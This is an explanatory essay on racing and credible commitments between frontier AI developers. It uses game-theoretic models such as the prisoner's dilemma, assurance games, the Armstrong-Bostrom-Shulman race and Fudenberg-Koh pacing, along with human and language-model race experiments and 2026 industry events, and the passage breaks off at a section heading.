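# Racing and credible commitments between AI developers

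## The developers, the race and the games used to describe it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Several of their chief executives say they would rather go slower but cannot while their rivals keep going. This may be true for some and just a convenient thing to say for others, and outsiders can't tell which from the statement alone. Economists and political scientists studied this problem in patent races and arms races long before language models existed. Their main tool is game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

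A race between AI developers is a contest in which each developer gains by being ahead, and speed raises a risk that falls on all of them. Without the shared risk, it would be ordinary competition, which is mostly good for customers. Each developer could go at whatever pace it judged safe if it gained nothing by being ahead.

### Who is racing, and for what

At the end of 2026, the leading developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, which makes Gemini; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX owns. Meta also builds its own models. The makers of open models, which anyone can download and run, are close behind. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, the research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones by only about four months.

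Leads among AI developers are short-lived. At the World Economic Forum's meeting in Davos in January 2026, Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, said that Google DeepMind had seemed to lag OpenAI a year earlier but that things now looked quite different. By June Anthropic had "pole position", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), which warned that the lead could be fleeting because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own build-out.

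The most obvious prize in the race is revenue. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in the World Economic Forum's transcript of the Davos session that revenue rises with capability, and he gives his company's revenue as $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure looks like an annualized rate reached in December, because the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a Wall Street Journal figure of $4.6 billion for the whole year. Anthropic disclosed in its S-1, the prospectus for its stock-market listing, that models less than six months old brought in over 80 percent of the last quarter's revenue.

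Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from 145 percent in the second quarter of 2026 to 45 percent in the third. The blog thezvi connects the drop with models that users disliked while OpenAI's were impressive, though data-retention problems and the season may have contributed. Growth of 45 percent in three months is still fast, but Anthropic has also committed itself to at least $417 billion in rent for chips and servers, regardless of its sales. Yeni Şafak calculates that this equals nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026. Commitments of that size make it hard for a developer to skip a generation of models.

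A lead in AI research might grow over time, because developers use their models to write code and increasingly to do AI research, so a better model speeds up work on the next one. People in the industry use "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, to mean AI systems improving AI systems without human involvement. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, told the Davos audience that fully closing the loop is still an unknown. If it happens, a few months' lead could become a lasting one. Otherwise, followers can keep catching up as they have so far. On thezvi's reading of Anthropic's S-1, the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to close the loop.

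Talent and influence are harder to measure. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) lists talent, the best models and the top test scores among the things the labs race for. The value of influence became clear in September 2026, when Amodei proposed that the frontier labs agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, objected that a handful of labs in one country would then write the rules for everybody, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

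The risks a company takes also fall on people outside it. Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that new models might come too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

### Matching claims and chains of matching

A matching claim is a developer's statement that it must match a rival's capability, or its lower safety standard, because the rival has acted or will act. Amodei made one at Davos when Beddoes told him he could just slow down. He answered that he could not, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace.

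Claims of this kind can form a chain of matching, a series of moves in which each developer justifies its own step by a rival's earlier or expected step. Suppose developer A has planned eight weeks of safety tests for a new model. It hears a rumour that developer B will release a model in March, so it cuts the tests to four weeks and releases in February, explaining that B would otherwise get ahead. B had planned to release in May, but after A's release it moves its own to March, skips the tests it has not begun, and cites A as the reason. A then starts its next training run before it has finished studying the model it is already selling, because B has just shown how fast it responds. Neither developer has lied, but A provoked the fast response it now cites, and B would not have released in March if A had not released early.

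Real sequences of moves are less clear than those in the games. Hassabis said at Davos that Google DeepMind had recovered its place by bringing back the intensity of a start-up and putting models into products more and more quickly. Beddoes noted that OpenAI had by then declared a "code red". OpenAI may have been reacting to Google DeepMind, but neither speaker gave OpenAI's reasons. Developers can also match each other's precautions. In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and within days Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, said that it would do the same.

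### Best replies, threats and promises

In economics, a game consists of players, the choices available to them, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. Payoffs are numbers that rank outcomes by everything the player cares about, so the payoffs of a developer that fears a catastrophe reflect that fear as well as its profits.

A player's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. In an equilibrium, every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies, so no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. In some games, a different set of strategies would give every player a higher payoff than the equilibrium does.

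Players often do not know one another's payoffs. Game theorists use the word "type" for the characteristics and preferences that a player knows about itself but other players may not. For example, one type of developer would stop if its rival stopped, while another would use the rival's stop to pull ahead.

A developer makes a threat when it says it will respond to a rival's move in a way that harms the rival ("if you race, we will race"), and a promise when it says it will respond in a way the rival would welcome ("if you slow down, so will we"). Either becomes a credible commitment when others expect the developer to carry it out because it will have reason to do so when the time comes. Sincerity is not enough, because the developer will choose whether to follow through after the rival has already moved.

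### Two games

Let two developers, A and B, each choose once between slowing down and racing, without seeing the other's choice. In the tables A's payoff comes first. The numbers are invented, and what matters is mostly their order. In the prisoner's dilemma they look like this:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B slows, A gets 3 by slowing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. The only equilibrium is for both to race, which gives them 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed.

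A's promise to slow down if B does isn't credible in this game, because once B has slowed, A gains 1 by racing. A's threat to race if B races is credible, but it gives B no reason to slow down, because B expects A to race whatever B does.

The assurance game differs in the ranking of two outcomes. Each developer now likes joint slowness better than a solitary lead, perhaps because it thinks the lead is not worth the danger:

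| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does best by matching B's choice, getting 4 rather than 3 if B slows and 1 rather than 0 if B races. The game has two equilibria in which each developer makes a definite choice, one with both slowing and one with both racing, and which one occurs depends on what each expects of the other. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, slowing gives A an average of 4*p* and racing gives it 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Slowing is therefore better when *p* is above 1/2.

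How sure A must be of B before trusting it depends on the stakes. If A trusts B wrongly, it loses 1 (it gets 0 instead of 1), and if it trusts B rightly, it gains 1 (4 instead of 3), so A needs to be at least 50% sure of B. If being left behind were worse, with a payoff of −2 instead of 0, A would lose 3 by trusting wrongly and would need to be more than 75% sure. Two developers who would both prefer to hold back together may therefore still race if each thinks that falling behind would ruin it.

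In the assurance game, a developer's promise to slow down if the other does is credible, because keeping it gives the developer a higher payoff than breaking it. A promise to slow down no matter what the rival does isn't credible in either game, because keeping it when the rival races lowers the developer's payoff by 1.

Real developers have more than two options. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Amodei announced on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks while smaller-scale research continued. That choice lies somewhere between the two rows of the table. Developers also interact repeatedly and can watch each other, which changes the outcomes they can sustain.

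### The exchange at Davos

The best-known statement of the assurance game by developers themselves comes from the same week in January 2026. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an economic model of firms that develop a dangerous technology, opens with it. According to the paper, Hassabis was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said "I think so". Amodei agreed, and added that an enforceable deal would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh take this as a sign that both firms would like to slow down if their competitors did too.

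The report they draw on, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*, gives a slightly different account. On the panel with Amodei, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good, and Amodei replied, "I would prefer that." Hassabis said "I think so" on another panel, when asked about a pause that every company and every country joined, so he did not say what he would do if only the other companies stopped. In the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei's remark about enforcement concerned geopolitical adversaries. He went on to say that if the United States stopped selling them chips, the remaining competition would be between himself and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out." He saw the problem as one between countries, and what he described between the two companies is close to an assurance game in which the players already trust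 each other.

Transformer calls the executives' position a prisoner's dilemma, saying that each would prefer to slow down but none will do so alone. Fudenberg and Koh read the same remarks as a wish to stop if the others stop. The remarks fit both games, because in each game both developers prefer slowing together to racing together, and slowing alone is the worst outcome. A chief executive in a prisoner's dilemma could therefore truthfully have said everything that Hassabis and Amodei said. The games differ in whether a developer would still slow down once its rival had done so and nothing stopped it from pulling ahead, and nobody at Davos asked about this.

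Such statements are also what game theorists call cheap talk, because making them does not directly affect the speaker's payoff, whether they are true or false. They had become much more common by September. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest labs all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

### The same racing, different remedies

A developer's conduct is no better than its statements as a guide to whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Two developers will race in a prisoner's dilemma, but they will also race in an assurance game if they distrust each other, just as fast and while making the same claims. A developer that races only because it expects its rivals to race is called a reluctant racer, and outsiders cannot tell it from any other racer.

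The problem is worse when developers may have different payoffs. Suppose A has the payoffs of the assurance game but thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B has those of the prisoner's dilemma and will race regardless. A then expects B to slow with a probability of at most 40 percent. Even at 40 percent, A's expected payoff is 1.6 from slowing and 1.8 from racing, so A races. If B in fact also has the payoffs of the assurance game and the same suspicion about A, both race and get 1 when they could have had 4, and each takes the other's racing as proof that its suspicion was right.

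The game between two companies can also change over time. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does as long as the risk is low compared with the profit from going further. When the risk is high compared with that profit, the firm prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. If the risk rises relative to the profit, developers who were right to ignore each other's offers of restraint may have reason to take them seriously a few years later.

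The two games still call for different remedies. Suppose good evidence raises A's estimate of the chance that B will slow down, from 40 percent to 60 percent. In the assurance game, A's best reply changes from racing (an expected payoff of 1.8, against 1.6 for slowing) to slowing (2.4, against 2.2 for racing). In the prisoner's dilemma, A's best reply is still to race, because racing's expected payoff is higher by 1 at every probability. Reluctant racers need justified trust, and inside evaluators of the kind that Amodei and Altman agreed to in September might supply some of it if rivals believe the evaluators' reports.

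Developers in a prisoner's dilemma need different payoffs. In an Associated Press article carried by the Los Angeles Times, Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute suggested that governments hold AI companies more responsible for the risks of their technology and limit their access to electricity and water. In the first table, a penalty of 2 for racing would be enough. Racing would then bring 2 against a rival that slows and −1 against one that races, and slowing would be better in both cases. The same penalty would work on reluctant racers, so a government that cannot tell which game developers are in has some reason to prefer penalties, provided that it can detect racing and reach every developer that matters.

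A narrower penalty achieves less. If the penalty of 2 applies only to a developer that races while its rival slows, that developer gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by slowing too. When both race, each still gets 1. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which slowing is the better choice only if the rival slows with a probability above 1/2, so the developers again need a reason to trust each other.

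## When a rival's advance makes racing the best reply

In the two games above, the developers start level and each moves once. But a developer that makes a matching claim usually means that a rival has pulled ahead of it or is about to catch up. Whether racing is then the best reply depends on how far apart the two are and on what the developer would gain from extra speed.

### Speeding up, carrying on or giving up

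Economists studied this question in the 1980s with models of patent races, in which firms pay for research and the first to finish gets the patent. Fudenberg, Gilbert, Stiglitz and Tirole published one such model in 1983, and Harris and Vickers others in 1985 and 1987. The firms in these models respond to their rivals' progress. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) summarises the papers as dealing with preemption (a firm moves early to shut its rival out), leapfrogging (a laggard jumps past the leader) and the discouragement of laggards, who spend less or leave because they no longer expect to win.

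The same lagging firm can respond to a rival's advance in opposite ways. Suppose a patent is worth 100, and the lagging firm, B, can quit at no cost, work at an ordinary pace for 5, or sprint for 20. Firm A's pace is fixed for now, and the chances of winning are invented.

| A's lead | B's chance of winning at ordinary pace | B's chance if it sprints | B's expected payoff at ordinary pace | B's expected payoff if it sprints |
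|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 60% | 45 | 40 |
| Short | 20% | 45% | 15 | 25 |
| Long | 2% | 8% | −3 | −12 |

B works at its ordinary pace while the firms are level, sprints if A takes a short lead, and quits if A takes a long one. Its choice depends more on how much extra effort would improve its chance of winning than on how high that chance is. B's chance is lower in the second row than in the first, but it spends more because a sprint now adds 25 points instead of 10.

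B's best choice also depends on whether A can respond. If A sees B sprinting and speeds up as well, the sprint might raise B's chance only to 30%, for a payoff of 10, and B would do better to carry on as before. When research progresses steadily and the leader can respond to every sprint, even a small lead may make the laggard drop out. The laggard has more reason to keep trying if progress comes in jumps that depend on luck.

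AI developers are probably less likely to quit than firms in patent races, because they earn money from models that are behind the best and have committed to large costs in advance, as Anthropic has with its rent for chips. If B has already committed to paying the 5, quitting in the third row brings −5 and carrying on brings −3, so B stays but still has no reason to sprint. A rival's lead is a reason to speed up only in the second row.

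### Paying for speed with safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams gain speed by giving up safety. A patent race, by contrast, may waste money, but a firm that hurries doesn't hurt anyone outside the race.

Each of *n* teams has a capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, whatever the losers' safety levels.

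A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter *μ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. When *μ* is large, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team can gain by cutting corners.

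Suppose two teams with full enmity know each other's capabilities, which are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If A chooses a safety level of 0.3, its score is 0.3. B can beat that with a safety level just under 0.1, which gives it an expected payoff of nearly 0.1, compared with 0 if it loses. A therefore has to lower its safety level to 0.2, which raises its score to 0.4. B could match that only by dropping every precaution, and disaster would then be certain if B won, so B gains nothing by trying. A wins with a safety level equal to its lead in capability, and the risk of disaster is 80%.

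In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, A's safety level would be 0.4. B would get 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it let A win, and slightly less than 0.2 if it won.

If B's capability rises from 0.4 to 0.5, A's safety level has to fall from 0.2 to 0.1 under full enmity, so a leader is right to say that a rival's progress forces it to take fewer precautions. If A's capability instead jumps to 0.9 while B stays at 0.4, A can keep its safety level at 0.5, and B still gains nothing by cutting its own. In this model, an advance is dangerous when it narrows the gap between the teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might reach the equilibrium in small steps, each cutting its safety a little in response to the other's last cut.

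The teams may also know less. Armstrong and colleagues solve three cases:

- **Nobody knows any capability, including its own.** Every team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if that is larger than 1. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*. The cut also adds ε to the risk in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*.
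- **Each team knows only its own capability.** A team with capability *c* chooses *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take bigger risks.
- **Everyone knows every capability.** The leader's safety level is its lead divided by *e*.

With *μ* = 1, the teams with capabilities 0.6 and 0.4 face a risk of 50% in the first case, 70% in the second and 80% in the third. Knowledge makes things worse for them because they are close. If the capabilities were 0.9 and 0.1, the risks would be 50%, 55% and 20%, since a leader that knows it is far ahead can relax. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the formulas give these risks:

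| Teams | Enmity | *μ* | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capabilities, not even their own. Armstrong and colleagues find that this holds generally and call it "the curse of too much information". Whether it is safer for teams to know all capabilities or only their own depends on the enmity between them, as the second and third rows show. More teams make the race more dangerous when teams know either no capabilities or all of them. When teams know only their own, more teams can make the race safer if skill counts for a lot, because a weak and therefore reckless team is then less likely to win.

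In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues argued that real teams were close to total ignorance, since they knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers in 2026 can test each other's released models within hours, so the first column no longer describes them well. It may still describe what they know about each other's unreleased models, which they can't test.

The model treats enmity as given, but firms may differ in how much they mind a rival's success. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which uses the same kind of race, suggests that a firm might prefer a rival's victory to a disaster because the advantage of being first may be modest and because a disaster may damage the wider economy that the firm cares about. In its formula, when two equally placed firms have full enmity, each firm's expected payoff is half the expected safety level. Both would therefore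 gain from a safer race before they know who is ahead. Once they know, a laggard with full enmity gains nothing from the leader's extra safety, so agreement may be easier to reach early.

### More rivals and more resources

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that each divide a limited budget between reaching AGI first and making it safe. In their model, if the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry spends more of them on speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

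AGI's expected value to a firm turns from positive to negative once the number of firms passes a critical point, yet the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an account published by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. With few firms, more resources can make AGI safer, which Dziuda attributes to firms having room to pursue both safety and new capability.

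One explanation for why the direction should change at exactly that point is that delay goes from being bad for a firm to being good for it. When AGI has positive expected value, avoiding delay is one reason to spend on speed. Extra resources shorten the wait anyway, so the firm can put a larger share into safety. When AGI has negative expected value, delay is the only benefit of going slowly. Extra resources throughout the industry remove much of that delay, so the firm has less reason to hold back.

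The same cut in computing power could therefore make a crowded race safer and a race between two or three firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A regulator would have trouble applying this because the critical number depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and nobody can measure either with confidence.

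The model gives more reason for hope about commitments than the prisoner's dilemma in the first section. According to the Harris School of Public Policy, if one firm can convincingly commit to moving slowly and spending more on safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Bueno de Mesquita adds that a company's call for industry-wide rules may be a self-interested request for relief from the pressure to race.

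Fudenberg and Koh point out that this model and Armstrong's are both static, meaning each firm decides only once. A laggard can't see whether the leader keeps its word before deciding, and a leader can't slow down after its rival gives up.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Someone who can make an irreversible investment now or later often does better to wait, because they may learn whether the investment is a mistake. Economists call this the option value of waiting. Fear of a rival reduces this value but does not always eliminate it. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, cites Weeds's earlier finding that enough uncertainty can make both competitors hold back even when the first mover takes the whole prize.

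Tan argues that a shared catastrophe changes this. Two players are developing AGI worth *V*. The first to deploy it pays a cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe, and the follower gets a share *S* of its value while the leader keeps the rest. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each player *D*. The expected payoffs are:

- Leader: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- Follower: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

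The catastrophe term, (1 − *π*)*D*, is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it drops out of the comparison. Leading is better when *V* is above *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*), however large *D* is. The leader's expected payoff is positive only when *V* is above (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/((1 − *S*)*π*), which rises with *D*. Tan calls the values between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because a player deploys there even though its expected payoff is negative.

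For example, let *V* be 40, *I* 10, *D* 200, *π* 0.8 and *S* 0. The leader expects 32 − 40 − 10 = −18 and the follower expects −40, so deploying is better by 22. If *D* doubles to 400, the payoffs fall to −58 and −80, and deploying is still better by 22. The leader breaks even only if *V* reaches 62.5 in the first case and 112.5 in the second, but in both cases a player prefers leading to following once *V* exceeds 12.5.

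The arithmetic is right, but it leaves out a third outcome, in which nobody deploys and both players get 0. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the rival will go ahead. If A thinks there is only a 40% chance that B will deploy when A holds back, waiting has an expected payoff of −16, which is better than the −18 from deploying. The size of the catastrophe, *D*, then affects A's choice again. At a 60% chance, A deploys when *D* is 200 (−18 against −24 for waiting) but waits when *D* is 400 (−58 against −48).

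The comparison also assumes that B would deploy at once and with the same risk. If A's waiting led B to deploy later, with a 95% chance of being safe, A's expected payoff as the follower would be −10, so A should wait. Tan partly accepts this point, granting that a leader that can reliably confirm its rival is still far from deployment can go back to weighing the danger.

Tan contrasts the result with a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), who found that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe outweighs the advantage of moving first. In that study a player can still decide whether to race, while Tan's model treats the opponent's acceleration as the default. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether a rival's deployment can still be influenced. Anyone who argues for matching a rival and takes the rival's deployment for granted has assumed the most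 important part of the conclusion.

A player that thinks it is safer than its rival has another reason to hurry. In the first example, suppose A believes its own system has an 80% chance of being safe and B's only 70%. A now expects to lose 60 instead of 40 by following, so the advantage of deploying rises from 22 to 42. This reason is stronger when a catastrophe would do more harm. Tan reads past statements by Amodei, Altman and Musk as arguments of this kind. Each of them can believe he is the safest, even though they can't all be right.

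Tan's players are states, and *S* is close to zero because the first to have AGI dominates the other completely. That is a strong assumption for companies, because their customers often use several suppliers and lagging models still sell. If the follower in the example kept 40% of the value, leading would be worthwhile only when *V* was above 62.5, so a player would wait at *V* = 40. Tan therefore recommends sharing the prize, along with a liability that falls only on whoever deploys an unsafe system. The liability would have to be 2*D* to make private incentives match the social cost. Tan admits that nobody could put up that much for a global catastrophe, although smaller sums would still help.

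### How people play a race game

These models describe what a calculating player should do. To test what people do, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 338 participants online and matched them in pairs for *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. Each participant played a company developing a technology and saw the opponent's earlier choices, progress, earnings and accumulated risk.

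In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earns more each round. Against a Safe opponent, Unsafe earns 2.4 and Safe earns 1. Against an Unsafe opponent, Unsafe earns 2 and Safe earns 0.6. The game lasts at least five rounds, then has a 0.2 chance of ending after each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who has moved further by the end wins 100, and players who tie share it. A player who wins or ties may then suffer a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which that player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

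The maximum strongly affects the incentives. At 60%, two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 each, and two who always choose Unsafe about 27 each. If one always chooses Unsafe and the other always chooses Safe, the first expects about 49 and the second about 5. With only these two strategies, this would be an assurance game. At 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the opponent does. Players can also use strategies that respond to each other's choices.

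Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, and the results supported neither. People chose Unsafe about equally often at a maximum of 60% and of 90%, and their attitude to risk, measured in a separate gambling task, didn't predict their choices. The accompanying evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population, fits these results poorly at its reference setting, predicting 98% Unsafe play at the 60% maximum and 1.9% at the 90% maximum. It fits better only with far more noise in how strategies spread.

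The researchers looked for other patterns in the 2,888 choices made from the second round on. The clearest was that players tended to match their opponent's previous choice. In the full statistical model, when a player had just chosen Safe and was level with the opponent, the player's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those who were further ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often, but this was only just statistically significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not in another (p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates point slightly the other way. The researchers looked for these patterns after their registered predictions had failed, so someone should repeat the experiment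 before anyone relies on the results. The researchers also warn that the patterns are only associations, because each choice depends on everything that has happened earlier in the game.

### Language models in the same game

Language models are cheaper to recruit than people, and some researchers use them as stand-ins. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven models play the two-player game and compared 60 records of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment. Both of the earlier experimenters also worked on this study. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and it ranged from 73% to 83% for Google's three Gemini models.

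GPT-5.4-nano's average is almost the same as the human average, but its patterns of play were different. Pham and colleagues sorted the records into eleven common patterns and found all eleven among the human players. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fit none of these patterns, and all of Claude Opus 5's fit just two. The opponent's last choice was the best predictor of what people did next. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap in progress, and for two of the Gemini models it was the risk level.

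In games with three to five players, GPT-5-nano behaved roughly as expected if falling behind encourages racing. It chose Unsafe in 20% of decisions when leading and 33% when last. The pattern reversed when one sentence in the prompt placed the personality of the company's executive at the risk-taking end of a scale. GPT-5-nano then chose Unsafe in 63% of decisions when leading and 50% when last.

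The models may not always have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with 685 questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated the expected payoff correctly only 17% of the time. The main comparison used seven other models, most of them newer, so they may do better. Still, a sensible-looking series of moves is poor evidence that a model has reasoned about the race.

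### From players to companies

Neither experiment had a version without a rival. Fernández Domingos and Han varied the risk but not the competition, so they can't say how much of the Unsafe play was caused by competition. Players may have chosen Unsafe partly because it paid more in every round.

The setback also hit only the player who caused it, and only if that player won or tied, so a loser kept its earnings however recklessly its opponent had played. In the models of Tan and of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, a catastrophe hits everyone, so this design leaves their main claims untested. When the risk is shared, people might be more careful because their choices could ruin others, or less careful because others could ruin them anyway.

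Participants in the experiment decided alone within a few minutes, for a small prize, whereas a company's decision passes through executives, investors and safety staff who may resign over it. A company's reputation and contracts also outlast any one race. Participants could see a running total of the risk a rival had taken, which companies can't. They also had no way to offer a deal, and could punish or reward each other only through their next move. The experiment makes it plausible that people answer one unsafe move with another, but a company that does the same might be following a calculation, a habit or its investors' wishes.

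## When developers can slow down together without a contract

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI research across the industry. They wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for pacing, or advancing capabilities slowly enough for work on risk prevention to keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he added that some useful forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and need government support.

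A formal agreement may take a long time. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two companies that care only about profit could slow frontier development together without one. Their firms watch each other and can change speed at any moment, which the firms in Armstrong's model cannot do.

### A race against a safety threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that races for one unit of time adds one unit of capability. A safety threshold represents the level of capability that alignment research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises at a constant rate *g* between 0 and 1. A firm at the threshold paces by moving at speed *g*, staying level with it.

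The risk depends only on the more capable firm's position. There is no danger while that firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster may happen at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disasters happen) stays the same or rises as the firm gets further ahead of safety. Pausing doesn't end the danger at once, because existing AI models stay above the threshold until safety catches up.

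A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, a firm with capability *A*ᵢ whose rival has capability *A*ⱼ earns exp(*αA*ᵢ − *βA*ⱼ) per unit of time. The firm's own progress raises its profit at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at the smaller rate *β*, so both earn more if they advance together. The firms discount later profits at rate *r*, and development costs them nothing.

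The hazard can change during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarize it with a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant hazard that would make racing forever from the threshold worth the same as it is under the actual, changing hazard. It is an average of the hazards along the way, weighted toward earlier dates because firms discount later profits and may not survive to earn them.

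### When racing, pacing or both can last

Fudenberg and Koh first look for equilibria in which each firm's speed depends only on where the two firms and the threshold now stand.

| Effective hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Firms can race, but firms level at the threshold can't pace forever |
| From (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) to (1 − *g*)*α* | Firms can race or pace, depending on what they expect of each other |
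| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Firms can pace, and racing in every situation is no longer an equilibrium |

The lower cutoff comes from comparing racing together with pacing together. A firm that races instead of pacing moves faster by 1 − *g*. If both race, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), and if the hazard is smaller than that, both prefer the race. An offer of restraint is then useless, because either firm could leave a pacing arrangement and get at least what mutual racing would bring, whatever its rival did.

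The upper cutoff applies to a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing. This firm gives up growth of (1 − *g*)*α*, because the rival's progress hurts it whether or not it slows down. If it is ahead and at the threshold, slowing down removes the risk until the rival catches up, which is worth the lost growth only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)*α*.

The distance between the cutoffs is (1 − *g*)*β*. If a rival's progress did not reduce a firm's profit, *β* would be zero and there would be no range in which firms prefer pacing but might still race. The more their products compete, the wider this range becomes.

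Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with *α* = 2, *β* = 1, *r* = 3, *g* = 1/2 and an effective hazard of 0.9. The cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0, so both racing and pacing are possible. Suppose first that the firms start level at the threshold, that the hazard above it is always 0.9, and that each firm must choose one course forever. The paper's formulas then give these values per unit of current profit, with the firm's own value first:

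| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 0.400, 0.400 | 0.256, 0.417 |
| **Firm races** | 0.417, 0.256 | 0.345, 0.345 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, since racing is better whatever the rival does. But the firms in the paper can respond to each other, and when a firm can match its rival at once, the game becomes close to an assurance game. If the rival starts racing as soon as the firm does, the firm never gets a lead, so it is choosing between 0.400 from pacing together and 0.345 from racing together. It should pace if it expects its rival to match whatever it does, and race if it expects its rival to race regardless.

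### What a leader gains or loses by slowing down

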